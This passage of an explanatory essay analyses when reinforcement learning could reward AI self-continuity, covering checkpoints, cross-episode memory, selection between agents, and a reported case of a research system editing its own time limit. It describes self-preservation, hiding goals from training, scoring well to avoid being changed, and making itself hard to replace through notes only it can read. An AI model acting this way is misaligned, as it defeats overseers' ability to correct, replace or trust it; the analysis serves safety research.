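With a checkpoint every 50 steps, the same formula applies to each of 20 stretches of 50 steps.

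| After an interruption | Expected steps at a risk of 0.1% | Expected steps at a risk of 0.05% | Saved by protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run starts again from the beginning | 1,720 | 1,298 | 422 |
| The run resumes from its last checkpoint | 1,026 | 1,013 | 13 |

Checkpoints remove about 97% of the benefit of protecting the process, ignoring the time needed to save them. They don't change the agent's goals or how it values shutdown. An agent trying only to finish the repair has much less reason to avoid a stop that sets it back 25 steps than one that sets it back 500.

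Agents are harder to checkpoint reliably than programs that only produce text, because the conversation and the contents of the container have to match. Otherwise, the agent may rely on a file that no longer exists. Zhou and colleagues save the files, the running processes and the conversation at the same point between two actions, usually while the model is generating its next response. Their system recovers from container failures 1.5 to 3.5 times as fast as their baseline. Without such a system, the usual remedy is restarting the whole attempt, and the median attempt in their measurements lasted almost eight minutes.

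Saved states have other uses in training. *SPROUT* (2026) resumes software tasks from intermediate points of earlier attempts to try different continuations. *SERO* (2026) saves a snapshot of the simulator at every state the agent visits, so that training can return to the same decision. The agent never sees these snapshots. In both systems, a new attempt can build on the work of one that has ended.

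When the training system saves the agent's work, the agent isn't rewarded for learning to save it itself. Training can reinforce saving only if the agent saves more in some attempts than in others, the saved work survives the interruption, and that work helps later in the same episode. Summaries written for compaction meet these conditions, but a note stored in a container that developers delete after every fault doesn't survive the interruption.

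In the compaction systems described here, the model that reads the summary is the one that wrote it, or an updated version of it. An agent that has learned to help whoever finishes the task and an agent that has learned to prolong its own run would therefore write equally good summaries and earn equal reward. A researcher could tell them apart by letting the agent either hand a half-finished repair to another model that is just as likely to complete it, or give up some reward to delay its shutdown and finish the repair itself. Only an agent that values its own running, or at least doing the work itself, would give up reward for the delay. To find out which, the researcher could offer the delay again after the repair is finished.

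### Simulated businesses

Training on a simulated business that closes when it runs out of money would reward avoiding bankruptcy, and the longer the simulation, the more profit an early bankruptcy would lose. In a one-year simulation, a shop that earns $20 a day would lose $6,100 of later profit by going bankrupt on day 60.

The published examples are tests, however. *Vending-Bench* (2025) has language models run a vending machine to measure whether they stay coherent over long periods, and a later version covers a simulated year. *AutoVend* (2026) lists it with other simulated businesses, including online shops and a supermarket, and most of these benchmarks score a model by its financial results. A benchmark score doesn't update a model's weights, so a model that avoids bankruptcy in one of these tests already had that ability. Developers may privately train models on similar businesses,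 but the benchmarks aren't evidence that they do.

In *Vending-Bench*, even the most capable model tested in early 2025 had runs that failed badly. Models misread the state of the business, such as believing an order had already arrived, and then pursued irrelevant problems or abandoned the task. These results don't suggest that their training had made them persistent, though newer models may well do better.

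Even if developers did train agents on such tasks, the reward would depend on the business staying solvent, not on the same agent continuing to run. If the agent's process crashed and another took over with the same accounts and stock, the business could keep earning. Good records would make the handover easier. Spending the shop's money to protect its own process would lower the agent's score unless a crash would otherwise have closed the shop.

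### A system that extended a time limit

In at least one documented case, an AI system tried to give its work more time. Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* relays a 2024 news report on The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that uses language models to carry out research. In one test, its experiments reached a time limit, and the system tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. In another run, it edited a script to restart itself, and the script then called itself endlessly.

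The time limit appears to have applied to the experiment, not to the language model editing it. If so, raising the limit would have prolonged a program that the task needed, without extending the model's own run. The script that restarted itself is even weaker evidence of self-continuity and looks more like a programming mistake, since calling itself endlessly kept it from producing a result.

Sakana AI was testing a system built on language models, and the report describes no training update that rewarded the system for changing its time limit. The simplest explanation is that the system changed the limit because it was preventing the system from finishing its task. But training could reinforce the same behaviour if an agent could edit its limit and the extra time raised its score. Developers can prevent this by enforcing the limit from outside the container, where the agent can't change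 it.

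## What memory and other links between episodes change

In ordinary training, the reset at the end of an episode removes everything the agent wrote. Developers can preserve some of it by giving the agent persistent memory, meaning notes, files or internal state written in one episode and readable in a later one. Memory can raise the later episode's reward, but it doesn't change which actions the algorithm credits for that reward, so memory alone doesn't lead training to favor any kind of self-continuity.

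### A note for the next episode

Suppose the coding agent tries to repair two faults in the same repository, one per episode, and normally passes the tests 60% of the time. At the end of the first episode, it can write a note explaining how the test suite works. Writing the note uses up commands and lowers the first episode's expected reward by 0.02, but it raises the second episode's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.70.

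Writing the note is worth −0.02 under per-episode credit, so training discourages it. The gain of 0.10 can only go to actions in the second episode, such as opening the note. Training would therefore teach the agent to read notes and avoid writing them.

The alternative is joint credit, which updates an action by the summed reward of several linked episodes. The developers would run the pair of episodes several times and compare the totals. Writing the note then changes the total by −0.02 + 0.10 = +0.08, so training reinforces it. If the agent writes a note in one pair out of a hundred, it takes about 7,200 pairs for this difference to equal its standard error. Developers can also discount later episodes by a factor *d*. The note then changes the total by 0.10·*d* − 0.02, which is positive when *d* is above 0.2.

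### Rewarding the note or its writer

Joint credit makes the note worth writing, but the writer may not need to be there when someone reads it. Suppose a successor takes over after the first episode, either a fresh instance with the same weights or a different model of equal ability.

| Chance of passing in the second episode | Writer carries on | Successor takes over |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 0.60 | 0.60 |
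| Note that both can read | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Note that only the writer can read | 0.70 | 0.60 |

In the first two rows, replacing the writer makes no difference, so joint credit rewards the note but not the writer's survival. In the last row, replacement loses 0.10, so an agent could earn reward by preventing it.

Let *L* be the later reward lost if the agent is replaced, *p* the chance of a replacement that the agent could avert by protecting itself, and *c* the cost of doing so. Under joint credit, protection is worth:

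d·p·L − c

Protection is worth +0.03 if there is no discounting, the chance of replacement is even, the loss *L* from replacement is 0.10, and the agent gives up 0.02 of reward to protect itself. If the successor does equally well, *L* is 0 and protection is worth −0.02. Training therefore rewards survival itself only if there is joint credit and replacing the agent causes a loss. As before, the agent must also be able to influence whether it is replaced, and must do so in some attempts but not others.

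Replacing an instance with a new one that has the same weights loses only the information the old instance hadn't saved, because the new one has the same abilities. Replacing the weights can also reduce ability if the new model is worse.

Replacement can also cause a loss because of how rewards are counted. In the example, the writer's total includes the second episode's reward no matter who earns it. If the developers counted only rewards that the writer earned itself, an even chance of replacement would lower its expected total by half of 0.60, and protection would bring a net gain of 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28 even with a perfect successor.

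### Training across several attempts

Joint credit across episodes goes back at least to *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), which trained a recurrent neural network to maximize its total discounted reward over a series of episodes, called a trial. All the episodes in a trial took place in the same maze or other small environment. The network updated its internal state at every step and kept it from one episode to the next, but lost it between trials.

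This is an early form of meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to learn new tasks quickly. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, explains that the weights change only once every *K* episodes, while the internal state adapts to the current task within those episodes. The network has to explore early to score well later.

In the maze, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a target and lost 0.04 per step. Suppose exploring a side passage takes 10 extra steps in the first episode and reveals a shortcut that saves 15 steps in the second. Exploring is worth −0.40 under per-episode credit and, without discounting, +0.20 under joint credit.

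Only the network that produced the internal state could probably use it, since another network would have different weights. But nobody replaced the network during a trial, and the network couldn't affect whether its state survived. Joint credit therefore reinforced gathering and using information, and the penalty of 0.04 per step favoured short episodes.

Long trials were also harder to learn from. On small random decision problems, Duan and colleagues' network earned a higher average total reward than the best hand-designed method in trials of 10 episodes (156 to 150), but a lower one in trials of 100 episodes (1,914 to 1,974). They suggest that the underlying training problem gets harder as trials get longer.

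Developers have since applied the method to language models. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, describe LaMer, which gives a model up to three attempts at one task, always from the same starting point. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the next attempt begins with the earlier transcripts and reflections in its context. For an action at step *t* of attempt *n*, the return is:

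G(n, t) = (discounted reward from step *t* to the end of attempt *n*) + 0.6·(reward of attempt *n* + 1) + 0.36·(reward of attempt *n* + 2)

LaMer uses the reward from the next attempt to train the reflection, so it directly rewards writing useful notes. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, it raised success rates by 11 percentage points in a box-pushing puzzle, 14 in Minesweeper and 19 in a simulated online shop.

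A LaMer trial ends as soon as an attempt succeeds. If success earns 1, succeeding on the first attempt is worth 1, on the second at most 0.6, and on the third at most 0.36. Training therefore favours actions that lead to early success and end the trial, even though the agent can also earn reward from later episodes.

*MAGE* (2026) rewards each attempt by its improvement over the previous one. With two attempts and no discounting between or within them, an action in the first attempt has a return of:

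(first score − 0) + (second score − first score) = second score

The first score cancels out. If the note from the earlier example lowered the first score by 0.02 and raised the second by 0.10, the note would be worth +0.10 instead of +0.08. This rule encourages an agent to sacrifice an early attempt for a later one, but the agent still gains nothing by extending the series.

An agent can carry memory between episodes without a special store. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) resets the environment after every attempt but keeps the full transcript in the model's context. Any model given the same transcript has the same information, so this kind of memory gives no advantage to the instance that produced it.

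### Training a model to write memories for another

In LaMer, the same model writes and reads the reflections. Other systems separate the two roles, as in the example with a successor. In *Memory-R1*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to maintain a store of facts from long conversations. For each new piece of information, the model adds an entry, updates one, deletes one or does nothing. A separate model, whose weights stay fixed during this training, then uses the store to answer a question. The first model receives a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise.

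In the paper's illustration, a user adopts a dog called Buddy and later mentions adopting another called Scout. An untrained writer treats this as a contradiction and overwrites the entry for Buddy. A trained writer updates the entry to cover both dogs, so the reader, a separate model, can answer that there are two. The writer's reward depends on the reader's answer, and the writer could be switched off before the question is asked without reducing that reward.

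The conversations span many sessions, but each write to memory is rewarded only for what happens soon after it. A training example starts with a partly built memory store and one new turn of the conversation, and the answer that follows determines the reward for the write.

*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) extended the episode boundary to whole conversations of 8, then 16, then 32 sessions. A 7-billion-parameter model writes the memory, and after the last session a fixed 120-billion-parameter model uses it to answer questions about the conversation. Each session's writes get credit for the questions whose evidence came from that session, so an entry written in session 3 can lose its reward if the writing model damages it in session 20. The reward also penalizes storing too much text.

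Comparing whole conversations can score some writes unfairly, because what the writer stores in one session changes the store it starts the next one with. A good write in session 20 may score badly because an earlier write damaged the store. *Memory-R2* therefore also repeats individual sessions from the same saved store and compares only those repeats. This is fairer, but each repeat is scored immediately after the session, so the score doesn't depend on whether the entry is kept through later sessions.

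*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) gives other reasons to avoid one shared score. An early write may matter only when a much later question depends on it, so most writes get no direct evidence of their value. A shared score rewards irrelevant writes along with useful ones and penalizes good writes that accompany a bad one. In small groups, every attempt often gets the same score, which gives GRPO no signal. The system instead scores each write by whether the new fact can still be recovered, whether the write stored irrelevant text, and whether later answers recover the evidence the write contributed.

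*MemQ* (2026) tracks which memories helped create others. When a later task succeeds, credit passes back along the chain of memories and shrinks with the number of links rather than with elapsed time. The method uses the resulting values to learn which memories to retrieve, so a memory can gain value from a success long after the episode that produced it. This rewards the continuity of useful memories more directly than the continuity of any agent.

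Memory doesn't always link episodes. *MemPO* (2026) trains an agent to retain information while it works on a single question, much as context compaction does with summaries. The table shows which rewards can be credited to an action in five of these systems.

| System | What carries over | Rewards that can reach an action | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RL²* | Internal state | All later rewards in one trial | The same network |
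| LaMer, from Jiang and colleagues | Transcripts and reflections | Up to three attempts at one task | The same model |
| *Memory-R1* | Stored facts | The answer after one write | A separate model |
| *Memory-R2* | Stored facts | Answers about that session, after up to 32 sessions | A separate model |
| *MemPO* | Information kept during a task | One question | The same model |

These training procedures don't let the agent influence whether it is replaced, so even those with joint credit have no survival behaviour to reinforce. That could change if developers trained agents on long projects in which they sometimes hand over to one another and can affect the handover.

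### When selection reaches across episodes

An algorithm can favour effects on later episodes even if its developers never chose joint credit. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith distinguishes the unit that developers call an episode from the period over which training punishes a model for ignoring consequences. He imagines a case where developers call each day an episode, and each day the agent can take +1 for itself or give +10 to the next day's agent.

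A simple policy gradient method should learn to take the +1. Today's agent chooses between 10 and 11 if yesterday's agent was generous, and between 0 and 1 otherwise, so taking the +1 scores 1 more either way. Carlsmith wonders whether an unexpectedly good day might still reinforce whatever the agent did that day, including being generous. It would, but it would also reinforce selfish choices on good days, and the two effects cancel if yesterday's choice doesn't help to predict today's.

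Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had tested a game of this kind, a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. Their name for the general phenomenon, auto-induced distributional shift, refers to an algorithm changing the situations or data it will meet later. The agent's reward depends on its current action and its previous one:

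| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step, but cooperating adds 1 to the reward at the next step. With the discount factor set to 0, the algorithm should ignore the next step, so an agent passes the test if it learns to defect. Agents trained with an ordinary policy gradient method almost always passed.

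The next experiment added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. After a set number of steps, it replaces the weights of the worst-scoring 20% with those of the best-scoring 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the reward and discount factor had not changed.

The table explains how this can happen. An agent that cooperates with probability *x* earns an average of:

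x/2 − 1/2

An agent scores 0 if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. The update within each agent compares two actions after the same history, so it favours defecting. The selection step compares agents with different histories, and the cooperative ones score higher on average because they benefit from their own earlier cooperation. Selection copies those agents' weights, including their tendency to cooperate.

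More frequent selection and larger populations made cooperation more common. Cooperation appeared even when selection happened after every step, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is receiving the benefit. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximized the summed reward of the last *T* steps, cooperation appeared only if *T* was above 1.

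Q-learning sometimes failed the test without any selection between agents. In three of five runs, the agent settled at cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeats whichever action it currently values more, so it tends to cooperate after cooperating, which earns 0, and to defect after defecting, which earns −0.5. Averaging these rewards can make the two actions look about equally good, even though defecting would earn more at any given step.

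Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each agent to a different copy of the game at every step. The benefit of cooperating then went to the next agent to arrive, which was a rival in the selection step. This reduced cooperation to near the level without selection, although it still reached 20% in one setting with ten agents. A successor's success had counted towards the writer's total in the note example, but here it counted against the agent that had made it possible, so agents no longer gained from helping their successors.

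The experiment shows that selection can reward an agent for helping its own future, which is the part of self-continuity that per-episode credit leaves out. It doesn't show an agent protecting itself, because each policy was a single number giving the chance of defecting, and an agent could affect whether the selection step overwrote it only by scoring well.

Carlsmith expects such outer selection to be much weaker than gradient descent in many cases. Choosing the best of 1,000 agents once conveys at most about ten bits, the information in ten yes-or-no answers, while a long training run makes thousands of updates to billions of weights. But selection can still matter where the updates exert no pressure, or where selection happens as often as it did in the prisoner's dilemma.

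### Agents that seek reward in later episodes

A model could also come to care about later episodes even if no link between episodes rewards it for doing so. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The agent can earn the same reward in training whether its goal is "collect coins for ten minutes" or "collect coins forever", so the updates need not favour either goal.

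Alignment researchers discuss a similar ambiguity in models that have learned to seek reward itself. Such a model might seek reward only in the current episode, or for every instance that shares its weights. In the second case, it would have an instrumental reason to protect its weights or its deployment, though not necessarily its current run.

Some of these researchers argue that training selects against the wider concern when episodes interact but developers score them separately. For example, a model might exploit a faulty test and then, in a separately scored episode, have to report honestly what it did. If it hides the exploit so that later instances can keep using it, it scores worse on the report. Similarly, when several instances work on the same codebase and each is scored on its own part, an instance that helps the others at the expense of its own part loses reward, just as the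 writer of the note loses 0.02.

This argument assumes that each instance is scored separately. If the developers scored the whole project and gave every instance the total, an instance could raise its own score by helping the others. The argument also assumes interaction. In isolated episodes with automatically checked answers, the wider concern rarely affects what a model does, so it doesn't lower the model's score and training does not tend to remove it.

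The wider concern is more plausible for other reasons. People usually write about an AI system by its model name, not as a particular instance, and developers train models to show a consistent character across conversations. A model might therefore begin reinforcement learning with a self-concept that already covers all its instances. Training that penalizes a model for acting on a concern for later episodes could also teach it to hide the concern instead of dropping it.

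A model that hides its concern for other episodes has to spend effort on reasoning that doesn't help with the task, and it may misjudge whether it is in training. Rewards in other training episodes are also easy to reach, so a model that cares about them is more likely to reveal its goal than a model with a distant goal. Narrowing the concern from all episodes to one may take only a small change in the weights.

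If a near-future model seeks reward, one tentative estimate gives a 55% chance that it cares only about the current episode, a 20% chance that it cares about later episodes and doesn't hide this, and a 25% chance that it cares about later episodes and hides this to protect its goals. These figures are judgements that rest largely on three guesses: that near-future models won't be good at protecting their goals, that their concept of self is easy to change, and that some of their training episodes will interact.

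### Behaving well to keep the same weights

A model could protect its goals by scoring well, because GRPO doesn't reinforce or discourage anything when every attempt in a group gets full marks. Suppose a coding model prefers long, elaborate programs but its graders prefer short ones. If it writes short programs throughout training, no update penalizes its preference for long ones, and it could return to writing them after deployment.

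The three requirements show what reward would reinforce here. Suppose that in half its attempts, the model reasons that it should write a short program to avoid being changed, and those attempts score 0.70 while the others score 0.60. The reasoning then has an advantage, and training makes it more likely. But the reward comes from the short programs, not from the model having kept its preference. A model that simply followed the graders' instructions would get the same reward without the effort of thinking about its weights.

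A preference for self-continuity can still last, because a lack of reward doesn't by itself remove it. A model can protect the preference by scoring well only if it already cares about its future behaviour, understands its training well enough to predict the updates, and acts on that understanding consistently.

### Which models developers keep

Once training ends, developers decide which models to deploy, retrain or discard. In this selection between models, survival is the outcome itself rather than a means to a higher score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that such choices could favour "influence-seekers", models that pursue their own selection for deployment, even at the expense of reward in the current episode. The broader term "fitness-seeker" also covers models that pursue something closely connected to being selected, such as reward.

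The organization, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, describes a test that could distinguish the two. Developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own training in an isolated container. A model that cares only about the current episode's reward should set its reward to the maximum, even if its developers then discard it. An influence-seeker should decline, because it would lose its deployment by accepting. The model might not believe the offer, however, and training against the test could simply make it more suspicious.

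Repeated testing could therefore leave developers with the models that are hardest to catch. Suppose that eight of ten candidate models openly misbehave in tests, one would misbehave but hides it, and one is well behaved. After the developers discard the eight, the model that hides its misbehaviour and the well-behaved model each make up half of the candidates, up from a tenth. Discarding the eight doesn't strengthen self-preservation in either remaining model.

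Selection can build up a tendency over several generations only if new models also inherit it from the ones that developers kept, for instance by starting from their weights or learning from their outputs. Carlsmith thinks that researchers' choices between algorithms and the general tendency of self-propagating models to become more common are too weak to matter much compared with gradient descent. Redwood Research argues that developers' final choice between models is important because it determines which one they use. Both can be right if gradient descent creates most of the differences between candidate models and developers then choose among those models. The argument about influence-seekers is theoretical, and its strength depends on how often training produces a model that can hide its goals.

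### Learning from live use

Developers can also keep training a model on the tasks it performs for real users. These episodes can be linked in ways that episodes in a container aren't, since a customer may return the next day with the same project, including the agent's earlier changes and any notes it left. But if the developers score each task separately, the agent's actions in an episode still get credit only for that episode's reward, so these links change little.

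A developer who wanted to reward lasting usefulness might credit an action with all of a customer's ratings over the following month. This would encourage good documentation, but it could also meet both conditions for rewarding the continued use of the deployed model. Suppose a customer has a 10% chance of switching to a rival product, which would reduce the agent's later reward by 1.0. The agent can cut this chance to 5% by storing the project's notes in a format that only it can read, which lowers today's rating by 0.02. Making itself hard to replace therefore raises its expected total reward by 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03.

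As with interrupted runs, the result depends on how developers score the missing data. If they give zero reward for a customer who leaves, the agent gains by keeping the customer. If they exclude these customers, the unreadable notes are worth −0.02, and the agent may gain by losing customers who give low ratings.

A simulation by Krueger and colleagues includes the second possibility. A news recommender is scored on how well it predicts which articles users will click, and what it shows them affects how likely they are to return. The recommender can therefore improve its score by driving away users who are hard to predict. With population-based training, its accuracy improved faster, and both the mix of users and their interests shifted faster. Moving recommenders between copies of the environment, which had worked in the prisoner's dilemma, didn't solve the problem.

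A tendency can also pass from one instance to later ones during deployment, without any training. Redwood Research suggests that a change in one instance's goals might spread to others through a shared memory bank. For example, one instance could write that the project's assistant should never be replaced, and later instances might follow the note because it looks like an instruction. They would then act to keep the deployed model in use even though no training update had rewarded doing so, and the developers could remove the tendency by deleting the note.
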